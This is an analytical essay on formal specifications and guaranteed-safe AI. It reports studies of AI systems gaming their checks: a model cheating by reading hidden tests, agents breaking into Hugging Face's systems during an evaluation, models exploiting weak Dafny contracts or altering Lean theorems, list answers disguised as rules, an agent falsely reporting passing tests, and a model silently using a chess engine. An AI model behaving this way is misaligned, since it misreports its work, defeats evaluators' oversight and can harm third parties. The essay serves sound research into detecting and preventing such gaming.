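Guaranteed Safe AI relies on a world model as well as a specification, and similar mathematics applies to both. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model *exploitable* if it ranks some policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. Over all stochastic policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it is trivial or ranks all policies correctly. Considering only a finite set of policies helps less than it does for rewards, because for some finite sets no useful model is unexploitable.

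The paper then ignores small reversals and calculates how far ahead a system can safely plan. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. The model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each if the planning horizon, in steps, is at most

H = ½ · (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

With ε = 1 and an error of 1 per cent, H is 11 steps, or 5.5 seconds for a car that decides every half-second. Reducing the error to one in a million extends H to 1,001 steps, or a little over eight minutes.

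This applies to a planner that uses a single imperfect model to search for the best policy. A proof like the one for the braking controller still holds if its model allows for everything the real car might do, because the proof covers the worst case and does not depend on ranking policies correctly.

### Does temporal logic avoid the problem?

The theorems about hackability concern rewards that depend on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by David Abel and others that such rewards cannot express every ranking of policies. Temporal logic can express some requirements that these rewards cannot, because a formula applies to a whole sequence of events. For example, after a collision, a car should stay still even if its cameras show an empty road. A reward that depends only on the current camera view cannot require this. Designers can often fix this by adding memory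 to the state, such as a flag that records whether the car has hit someone.

Discounting causes another difference. Suppose a reward for reaching a destination loses 1 per cent of its value every second. A route that takes 10 seconds and succeeds 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.81, while one that takes 60 seconds and always succeeds is worth 0.55. Under the formula "eventually arrive", the second route is better, because delay doesn't count. The second route is also better under a single undiscounted reward on arrival.

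Greater expressiveness does not prevent hacking, though. For example, a policy satisfies the formula "if a pedestrian is waiting, the car stops before the crossing" with probability p_stop at a given crossing, and p_stop is the proxy from the earlier example. A car trained to raise that probability could therefore move from always slowing down to the dangerous mixture of sometimes stopping and sometimes driving through.

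A formula could still reduce the pressure to keep optimising, as Dalrymple and colleagues intend, but only if it captures enough of the goal and a policy can satisfy it with certainty.

Many formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) are also hard to learn from experience. An objective is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a finite amount of experience. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula meets this standard if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true.

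"The car never collides" fails this test, because no finite drive can confirm it. Suppose one road has no risk of collision and another has a risk of one in a billion per hour. A car that drives for ever will almost certainly crash on the second road but never on the first. No fixed amount of driving is enough to distinguish such roads reliably, because the risk could always be smaller. The red-light rule "the car stays behind the line until the light is green" also fails, because the light may stay red for any length of time.

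Discounted rewards do meet the PAC standard, since events in the distant future hardly affect the total. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) extends this result to any computably continuous objective, which roughly means one whose value a procedure can approximate as closely as required.

The negative result is less serious for cars because trips end. Engineers can replace "never collides" with "does not collide in the next two hours", which can be checked in a fixed number of steps. The impossibility also applies only when the learner may face any environment at all, so a trusted world model could get round it. Adding a time limit makes the formula learnable in principle, but learning to avoid very rare collisions may still take an impractical amount of driving. A PAC guarantee ensures only that the algorithm reliably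 learns the objective it was given, such as counting stops, even if that objective is the wrong one.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides can accept all of these theorems and still disagree, because the theorems don't establish how often training leads to a harmful reversal or how much harm results. Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring hackability by the probability that optimisation encounters each policy. This would require assumptions or data about real training.

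A direct test would have separate teams write objectives for the same simulated car. One team would rank rules, another would prove safety against a model, and a third would let the car treat its objective as uncertain. A panel would judge complete drives by standards none of the teams had seen. Researchers would then train larger networks for longer and check whether the panel's ratings kept rising with scores on the teams' own objectives.

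If the ratings for ranked rules levelled off without falling, that would be strong evidence that an approximate objective can be safe to optimise. If they fell, and the car with the uncertain objective kept improving or asked for help in time, the case for provisional goals would be much stronger. The panel would also be an imperfect proxy, but the cars would not have been trained to satisfy it.

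The drives would have to include rare emergencies, because ordinary traffic reveals little about how any of these cars would respond to a person trapped underneath. Training would also have to continue well after the results looked good. In Pan and colleagues' motorway simulation, a researcher who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merge without trouble.

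## Whether trained systems exploit gaps in formal specifications

Nearly every simplified objective can be hacked in theory, but the theorem does not establish how often trained systems do so. Pan and colleagues observed reward hacking in small networks. Large language models now do it often enough to make measurements of their abilities unreliable.

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR says a model is cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected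 answer.

The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its test suite also has only five tasks, out of 228, that are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

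METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, but its post gives no percentage. It also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. The results therefore show that cheating can change a headline measurement more than twentyfold, but not how often Sol would cheat in ordinary use. METR warns that a model that misbehaves less openly may have learned to avoid detection, so a lower rate of detected cheating in a later model would not necessarily be an improvement.

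The damage can also spread beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Dalrymple expected a proof checker to be much harder to hack than software tests. Researchers have now trained language models against formal checkers in several experiments.

### Training on a proof checker

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis supervised by Max Tegmark, describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each program has a formal specification, called a *contract*. The contract's "requires" clauses state what the program may assume about its inputs, and its "ensures" clauses state what must be true of its result. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the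 contract for every permitted input.

Tan started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each task contained a problem in ordinary language, a contract, sometimes some helper functions, and an empty program for the model to fill in. The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Tan used 618 for training and kept 265 for validation. During training, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each solution earned:

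- 1 point if it compiled, verified and passed a check for cheating;
- 0.1 points if it compiled and passed the check but did not verify;
- 0 points otherwise.

The check for cheating guarded against two tricks. A model could weaken the contract, for example by replacing "the list is sorted" with "true", so the check compared every requires and ensures clause with the original. A model could also use Dafny features that make the verifier accept a program without a real proof, so the check rejected explicit uses of them, such as "assume false".

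The average validation score rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. The latter score includes partial credit, so it implies that between 53 and 58 per cent of the solutions verified. By step 500, the training score had risen further, to 0.752, while the validation score had fallen to 0.539, which suggests overfitting.

Tan then examined the model's answers to five validation problems, which the training software had logged at each checkpoint. The answers had become short and changed little between checkpoints. Two of them show how the model was getting its points.

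In the first problem, Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result be zero or more, and the model's program returned 0 for every input. The second problem was to compute the remaining area of a farm. Its contract required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b). The prompt included the full function, a·b − a − b + 1, and the model's program simply called it.

Tan calls both *specification hacking*. Neither program altered its contract or used an escape hatch, so the check for cheating had nothing to detect. The verifier's result was also correct, since both programs met their contracts for every input.

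But the two programs fail different goals. The cowbell program would be useless to somebody who wanted to pack cowbells. The farm program would give its user the area that the contract specified, using code that a sensible programmer might also have written. It defeats only Tan's own goal of training a model to work out algorithms for itself.

Tan saw a third pattern, in which the model settled on standard templates that compiled but did not verify. These earned the 0.1 points of partial credit.

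Every prompt described the problem in ordinary language and so contained the information needed to recognise a useless answer, but the score did not depend on that description. Five problems out of 265 are enough to show that the model exploited weak contracts, but far too few to show how much of the rise to 0.581 came from doing so.

### Removing the weak contracts

Tan then filtered the tasks, this time starting from all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a benchmark called Vericoding. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one from 0 to 3 on how faithfully its contract matched the description, how much of the solution the contract gave away, and how difficult the task was. Of these tasks, 1,149 passed, including only 196 of the 677 that came from APPS.

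The 7-billion-parameter model's validation score on the filtered tasks rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. The training score fell too, so overfitting does not explain the decline.

The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 supports Tan's view that the first score was inflated, but it doesn't measure how much of that score came from hacking. The filter also removed the easiest tasks, including any that the model could have solved honestly, and the second run drew on additional sources and required a different output format.

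Weak contracts also have a disproportionate effect on what a model learns. Tan's training method compares the eight solutions to a problem with each other, so it learns nothing from a problem on which all eight earn the same score. With a simple pass-or-fail score, and a probability p that each solution passes, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

For a hard problem with p = 1 per cent, the chance of a mixed result is about 8 per cent. If the contract also accepts a trivial answer that raises p to 20 per cent, the chance rises to 83 per cent. The model is then about ten times as likely to learn from the problem, but it learns the trivial answer. Removing problems with weak contracts makes the score more accurate but leaves the model with much less to learn from.

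Tan got better results on the filtered tasks by changing several things at once. Tan used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, allowed it up to four attempts at each problem, and gave it the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of validation problems it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent. In the logged validation runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, so the model had mostly learned to write better first drafts rather than to repair its mistakes.

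### Proofs of a different claim

Tan's model was not allowed to change the contract. A model that also writes the specification can make the proof easier. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with Dafny, trained a model to write specifications for existing code and rewarded it when the verifier found them consistent with the code. The study reports that the model exploited this reward by writing weak specifications that passed trivially. The extreme case is "ensures true", which every program satisfies. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore adds test cases that an accurate specification should reject, and gives a higher reward to specifications that reject more of them.

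Mathematical proofs have the same weakness. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a formal proof. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), which describes a 560-billion-parameter model for writing Lean proofs, explains that a complete proof may not match the assigned theorem, because the model may have altered the theorem's definition or invented its own axioms.

Suppose a model has to prove in Lean that a braking controller never lets a car hit a wall. If the model redefines "hit" so that nothing counts as a hit, Lean will accept a very short proof, because every step is valid. If it adds an axiom stating that the car never hits the wall, the proof is even shorter. Lean checks both proofs correctly, but neither is evidence that the controller will keep the car from hitting the wall.

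Meituan's team addresses this by converting the original statement and the model's proof into syntax trees, which show the structure of each formula. The team rejects the proof if the two trees do not match.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, build a similar check into the reward itself. Their scores make altering the specification worse than an honest failure:

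| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

Ma and colleagues also fix the number of proof obligations before the model starts, so it cannot earn reward by adding easy ones. After training with this reward, their largest model wrote programs that verified against the original specification for 93.5 per cent of held-out Dafny problems, up from 66.1 per cent. This is much better than Tan's result, although the model was larger and the problems were different.

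These checks all protect the supplied specification. None of them would reject the program that returned 0 for Cowbell Packing, because its contract was intact.

In a further experiment by Ma and colleagues, the model had to repair a fault in a real Python project, and also to write and verify a small program that captured the required behaviour. At best, 88.1 per cent of held-out attempts included a complete proof, but only 72.5 per cent of the repairs passed the project's own tests, which the model never saw. The proof covered the small program and not the repair, so the model could produce a valid proof and a faulty repair without cheating.

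### Lists disguised as rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. Each puzzle gives a model facts about some trains, such as the colours of their cars, and the direction each train is heading, east or west. The model has to state a logical rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

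The ordinary checker applies the model's answer to the trains and checks whether each one gets the correct label. But a list such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound" also passes, although it contains no pattern. Helff and colleagues therefore added a second checker, which renames all the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not. An answer that passes the first checker and fails the second counts as a *shortcut*.

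Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, a quarter of them in the hardest group. The results for some of the models were:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
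| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 0 | 2% |

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. None of the eight models trained without RLVR took a shortcut. Difficulty alone cannot explain the shortcuts, since GPT-4.5 solved as few of the hardest puzzles as OLMo-3.1 but never listed names.

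The link between RLVR and shortcuts is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. RLVR seems to make shortcuts possible but not inevitable. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts, although OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, started to take them. GPT-5 mini took none at low effort. For OpenAI's models, the researchers had to presume which training method the company used.

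Some answers listed the trains openly. One from GPT-5 looked like a proper rule, but it defined an eastbound train as one that contained any car from a list of specific cars. Helff and colleagues see this as a worrying sign that training rewards concealment. The model may also have written its answer as a rule only because the task required one. The researchers had no access to the model's reasoning, and the answer alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

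Helff and colleagues' training experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and the other with the renaming checker. In the first copy, the scores from the two checkers rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the second copy, there was almost no gap. Since only the checker differed, the incomplete check probably caused the shortcuts. The researchers caution that they studied a single kind of puzzle, and that larger models may behave differently in training.

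The renaming checker worked because the researchers already knew which shortcut to exclude. If a model instead identified each eastbound train by a combination of properties that no other train had, such as a short red car behind a long blue one, its answer would still pass after the trains were renamed, even though it only listed them. Like Tan's guards, each improvement to the checker closes only the gaps that somebody has thought of.

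### Proving that a task is broken

Another approach is to look for faults in a task before giving it to a system. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for programming tasks whose descriptions contradict their tests. An agent can pass these tests only by violating the description. In one example, an agent removed a security defence despite instructions to preserve it, because a corrupted test required the removal, and then reported that all the tests passed.

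SpecGuard uses a language model in three roles. The first agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. The second translates the tests into Lean. The third connects the two, so that each test applies to the right part of the specification. Lean then checks a proof of

¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f))

which means that no program f can satisfy both the specification and the tests. The first agent never sees the tests because a corrupted test could otherwise corrupt the specification too.

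Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, after altering the tests to contradict the descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a judge that took a majority vote over five verdicts by a language model. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, the results were:

| | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks reported as broken | 57.0% | 60.2% |
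| Broken tasks reported as sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Broken tasks with no verdict | 34.9% | 0% |
| Sound tasks reported as broken | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more of the broken tasks and raised fewer false alarms. But SpecGuard seldom clears a broken task and usually supplies a proof, which it did for 51.1 per cent of the broken tasks. A cautious company that also held back every task without a verdict would stop about 92 per cent of the broken tasks, along with about 24 per cent of the sound ones. Other models detected more, up to 72.8 per cent with Claude Fable 5.

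A proof of conflict is reliable only if the formalisations it uses are faithful. Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 of the formalisations behind successful proofs and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In a separate audit of 99 wrong verdicts, 69 per cent of the errors came from the step that connects specification and tests, and none came from Lean's proof checking.

They also collected 22 real conflicts from recent software projects, without selecting those that would be easy to formalise. SpecGuard identified nine, eight of them with a Lean proof. It reported no conflict in one case and gave no verdict in the other twelve.

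SpecGuard looks for tasks that no program can satisfy, which is useful against faulty or sabotaged tests but would not have helped with Cowbell Packing. That task's contract omits nearly everything in the description but does not contradict it, because a program that packed the cowbells correctly would also return a number of at least zero. Tan's model exploited contracts that too many programs could satisfy.

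### Does clearer wording help?

Some apparent reward hacking may be an honest reading of an unclear instruction. Hoang (2026) investigated this in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* by repeating a chess experiment by Dean Valentine in November. The prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" against some of the best chess programs, and that only a win would score. It neither allowed nor forbade the use of a chess engine.

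Astra used the engine Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned using the engine in its final report. Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short definition, which described it as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or other tools. Astra read it at the start of all five new games, did not use the engine, and lost every game.

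Hoang then tested 41 shorter wordings three times each, and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Astra never used the engine with three of these five. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten, and defining ability as "your own knowledge" reduced it to three in ten.

The drop from 20 out of 20 games to 0 out of 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but five games are too few to show that Astra has stopped using the engine. If Astra still used the engine in 45 per cent of games, it would play five games without it about once in 20 tries.

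Hoang cautions that this was a small experiment on one test and one model, and that Hoang used Astra through a subscription without independently confirming that this matched the original setup. Hoang also considers the original result partly valid, because a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the player should choose the moves. Hoang mainly argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking a stated one, and that an experiment should be able to distinguish them.

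In a reply to the post, Brendan Long objects that people need to know in advance that a system will do what they intend. Hoang already knew about the engine and could try wordings until one stopped Astra from using it. People writing a safety rule often don't know which loophole to look for, and they may not get a second try. Clear wording is not always enough. GPT-5 nano took shortcuts in more than a third of the train puzzles, even though it was explicitly asked for the underlying pattern.

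Better wording in the prompt would not have fixed Tan's first training run, because the score depended only on the contract. With a clearer description of Cowbell Packing, returning 0 would still have earned a full point.

### Experiments that could settle it

The size of the problem in Tan's experiment would be fairly easy to measure, because APPS problems come with ordinary test cases that were not used in training. Somebody could run every verified program from every checkpoint on these tests and count the failures. The program that returns 0 would fail and the one that calls the farm function should pass, so the count would separate useless programs from merely unoriginal ones. If the share of failures rose during training, the model would be learning to exploit its contracts.

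A second training run should then use the same problems with repaired contracts. Any difference between the runs would come from the contracts rather than from easier problems or a new output format as in Tan's comparison.

In the chess experiment, researchers could ask fresh copies of Astra before any game whether using an engine would count as "your ability" under the original prompt. Hoang's explanation would look right if nearly all said yes. If nearly all said no and other copies still used the engine, unclear wording would not be the cause. The researchers should also write their clearer instructions before they see how a model cheats, and try them on many tasks and on models from several companies, to learn how well clear wording works against loopholes nobody has found yet.

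## Whether a goal in ordinary language can be turned into logic faithfully

Tan's model earned points for useless programs because some contracts required much less than the problem descriptions did. Preventing this requires a faithful translation from ordinary language into logic, and no proof can establish that a translation is faithful.

A proof cannot show that a formula matches what a person meant, because a proof connects formal statements and what a person meant is not a formal statement. An engineer could write the intended meaning as a second formula and prove it equivalent to the first, but this would not show that the second formula matches what the person meant. Adding a third formula would leave the same problem.

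Sogokon and colleagues describe a project that checked an unmanned aircraft's control system against the Rules of the Air. The rules run to about 15,000 words, and the researchers turned three short passages into logical formulas, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must turn right. The result depends on those formulas meaning what the regulators intended, which the verification software could not test.

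A single case in which the formula gives an answer that the rule's author rejects shows that the translation is wrong. Agreement on many cases makes the translation more credible, though the next case could always differ. Sometimes the author has never considered a case and has no answer. The formula then has no existing intention to match, so the engineer has to decide what the answer should be.

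### Two meanings of "endangered"

German traffic law requires that when a car moves into the left lane to overtake, "no following road user shall be endangered". In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues translated this rule into temporal logic and defined its terms in the proof assistant Isabelle.

Their legal analysis, which cites German court decisions, allows a car to pull out even if the driver behind has to slow down, as long as that driver can do so safely and the cars do not collide. One way to formalise this, for a follower who is going faster, is

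□(startsOvertaking → gap > (v_r − v_f)·ρ + (v_r − v_f)² / (2b))

Here v_f is the speed of the overtaking car, v_r is the speed of the car behind it, ρ is the following driver's reaction time, and b is the hardest braking that still counts as safe.

The formula that Rizaldi and colleagues adopted requires something else. The follower must be able to stop without a collision even if the overtaking car brakes as hard as it can. Their legal analysis discusses this emergency standard in connection with returning to the right lane, and they apply it to pulling out as well. If both cars can brake at a rate of B, the condition is

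□(startsOvertaking → gap > v_r·ρ + (v_r² − v_f²) / (2B))

The two readings disagree in both situations below. The reaction time of 1 second and the value of 8 metres per second squared for B come from an example by Rizaldi and colleagues. The speeds, the gaps and the value of 2 metres per second squared for b are invented.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of overtaking car | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
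| Speed of car behind | 35 m/s (126 km/h) | 50 m/s (180 km/h) |
| Actual gap | 30 m | 200 m |
| Gap needed if the follower must be able to slow down gently | 11.3 m | 255 m |
| Gap needed if the follower must be able to stop in an emergency | 55.3 m | 181.3 m |

In case 1, the driver behind slows down gently and never comes closer than about 19 metres, so the first formula permits the manoeuvre. The second forbids it because the cars would collide if the overtaking car suddenly braked as hard as it could. In case 2, the driver behind could stop in an emergency, but would have to brake at about 2.6 metres per second squared even in normal traffic. The second formula permits this and the first forbids it, so neither formula is more cautious than the other in every case. Raising b from 2 to 3 would make the first formula permit case 2 as well, and the rule itself does not give a value for b.

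Rizaldi and colleagues proved in Isabelle that their distance checker is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts a distance exactly when the assumed braking would not cause a collision. The proof is valid however the law is read, because the theorem is about braking and does not contain the word "endangered".

### What each check can find

Both formulas would pass a syntax check, which finds misplaced brackets and undefined terms. A consistency check finds rules that nobody can obey together. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* reports such a conflict in German motorway law itself. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let cars in one at a time. The regulations do not make the second rule an exception to the first. A consistency check would not flag the two readings of "endangered", because a large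 enough gap satisfies both.

A rule holds vacuously when it is satisfied only because its condition is never met. Rizaldi and colleagues' software recognises an overtake only after the car has moved into the next lane and returned to its original one. If the car never returns, the software discards the first lane change, so a driver who cuts in dangerously and stays in the left lane satisfies the rule vacuously. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* instead follows court rulings that count passing another vehicle as overtaking. The usual vacuity test, which checks whether a rule's condition can ever be true, would miss the problem in Rizaldi and colleagues' version, since completed overtakes make the condition true. To find it, a tester would have to try a drive in which the car stays in the left lane.

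Another method is to introduce a fault into a correct program and check whether the specification rejects the resulting *mutant*. German law also requires drivers to return to the right lane as soon as possible. A simulated car failed Rizaldi and colleagues' first version of this rule, "return exactly when it is safe", but passed a weaker one, "return only when it is safe". A mutant that never returns would expose the difference, because the weaker formula accepts it. But testers have to know that a mutant is wrong, and a car that pulls out in case 1 is faulty under only one of the two readings of "endangered".

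Engineers can also translate the formula back into prose and ask the rule's author to compare it with the original. This should catch a reversed condition, like the one in the telecoms rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. It is less reliable when the new prose is as vague as the original. Almost anyone would accept "The overtaking car keeps a safe distance from the car behind". "The car behind could stop even if the overtaking car braked at 8 metres per second squared" is a better back-translation because people are more likely to dispute it. If a language model writes the prose, it may hide an error by describing what the formula was probably supposed to mean.

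Comparing independent translations catches random mistakes. Suppose five translators each get a rule wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong less than 6 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, for example by misreading the same word, the majority is still wrong 20 per cent of the time. Translators who rely on the same source can also repeat its mistakes. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* agrees with Rizaldi and colleagues that not endangering a follower means keeping a safe distance, but it took that definition from their paper, so the agreement adds little evidence.

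A solver can sometimes prove that a new formula is equivalent to a trusted reference formula, or find a situation where the two differ. But somebody also had to translate the reference from prose, so it may not be faithful either.

Engineers can show the rule's author situations where the candidate formulas differ and ask, for example, "should the car be allowed to pull out in case 1?" The answers check the intended meaning directly, and the author doesn't need to read logic. If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten questions are enough to choose among a thousand formulas. The method fails if none of the thousand is right and no question reveals it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* used a related check, running its formulas on recorded traffic, and found errors in how it had defined some terms.

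### How well language models write specifications

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested six models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Experts first spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing a reference specification for each problem in Rocq, a proof assistant. The models then wrote their own specifications for the same problems.

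One problem is to sort every third element of a list and leave the rest alone. The experts' specification requires that the output contain the same elements as the input, that the other positions be unchanged, and that the elements at every third position be in ascending order. Without the first requirement, a program could replace every third element with zero and still satisfy the specification.

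To test a specification, a model had to prove in Rocq that it accepts known correct pairs of input and output, about 756 per problem on average. Yang and colleagues also mutated the reference programs to produce ten wrong outputs per problem, which a good specification should reject. They used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to write the proofs for this comparison because it had done best on the experts' specifications. The table includes four of the six models:

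| Author of the specification | Compiled | Accepted the first correct case | Accepted all correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Not given | 75.6% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 46.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 45.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 12.2% | 4.3% |

The best model scored 28 per cent, close to the experts' 30.5 per cent. Most of the experts' specifications probably failed because the prover could not finish the proofs, not because they were wrong. A successful proof is good evidence that a specification accepts a case, but a proof can fail because of either the specification or the prover, so the scores do not measure the share of specifications that were correct.

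Every specification that accepted all the correct cases also passed the test on wrong outputs, and Yang and colleagues conclude that such specifications are usually precise. But this test was weaker than the first. A language model judged whether the specification accepted each wrong output, and a proof was attempted only if the model answered "yes", so a mistaken "no" would have let a weak specification through.

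Along with each description, the models received a program that solved the problem correctly, an advantage that someone writing a driving rule could not give them. The experiment therefore measures how well models can describe known behaviour in logic, which is easier than working out what somebody wants from prose alone.

This may explain why Yang and colleagues found that models failed mostly by writing invalid Rocq, not by choosing the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in work on agents, where translations are usually valid but often have the wrong meaning. On one benchmark, 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their survey's main findings as very low, so these percentages may not apply elsewhere.

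Yang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may well write better Rocq. VERINA, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean that Ye and colleagues released in 2025, tests code, specifications and proofs separately. The best model in its original evaluation, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote sound and complete specifications for about half of the tasks. Tan's proof-writing agent later solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved VERINA tasks, but this result concerns writing proofs, not specifications.

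### Assertions inside a program

Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, asked models to specify a program's intermediate steps using *assertions*, conditions that the computer checks while the program runs. For example, a program that merges overlapping time intervals first has to sort them by start time. A useful assertion checks that order just before the merge. A faulty program that sorts by end time would put the interval from 10 to 20 ahead of the one from 1 to 100, and the assertion would fail.

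An assertion that the list's length is at least zero is always true, so it cannot detect errors. An assertion that the intervals do not overlap before the merge is too strong, because the merge is meant to remove overlaps.

Le-Anh and colleagues measured whether assertions ran, whether they held in correct programs, and whether they rejected mutants. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.90, 0.63 and 0.26 on these measures. Checking syntax alone would therefore have made the model look much better than it was. The smallest model they tested, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.83, 0.28 and 0.17.

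They then trained models on assertions that had passed checks against both correct programs and mutants. Across the Qwen models, this raised the second score by up to 55.8 per cent and the third by up to 358.1 per cent relative to the untrained versions. The gains suggest that models can learn to avoid trivial assertions if training penalises them.

However, the method needs a correct program to start from. Le-Anh and colleagues accepted a program as correct if it had more than 30 tests and passed them all. If a driving controller pulled out at the wrong distance and its tests missed the error, the training would favour assertions that describe the wrong distance.

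### Mistakes by human experts

Informal mathematical statements are easier to turn into logic than traffic laws because they are already precise, but formalising them is still difficult. According to Tan, a team of experts working to formalise a recent result by Peter Scholze needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean.

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) audited a widely used set of competition problems that people had written in both prose and Lean. They found discrepancies between the two versions in more than half of the problems. They also had one model translate each problem from prose into Lean and another prove the result. Only about 36 per cent of the problems ended with a proof that matched the original prose. Multiplying the published scores for the two steps, 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proof, would suggest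 about 67 per cent. After the researchers corrected the problems, the best result rose to 70 per cent.

Some of these discrepancies were simplifications that a mathematician might tolerate. *ReForm* (2025), a study of mathematical translation unrelated to the similarly named Dafny study, reports errors of meaning in up to 38.5 per cent of formal statements written by human experts. Both audits examined benchmarks that researchers had used for years, so many people had worked with the wrong statements without correcting them, presumably because they were trying to prove the statements rather than compare them with the prose.

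These figures make the comparison with language models less one-sided. A company that used an expert's translations instead of a model's would still need the checks described above.

### Turning company policies into logic

Amazon Web Services sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which turns a company's policy document into logical rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them. When Amazon made the tool generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy".

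*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), by Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, describes a system that checks answers against formal rules. A language model drafts the rules, and people can correct them. The system translates each answer into logic several times and compares the translations. The paper reports soundness above 99 per cent, meaning that nearly every answer the system marks as valid is valid.

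Both figures come from the vendor. Soundness also does not measure how many valid answers the system fails to confirm, so a system that confirmed only the most obvious ones could score very well. It matters more to customers how accurately the system translates their own policy. An average over other policies gives only a rough idea of this, especially if the customer's policy contains words like "reasonable" or "endangered".

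### Leaving the specification in prose

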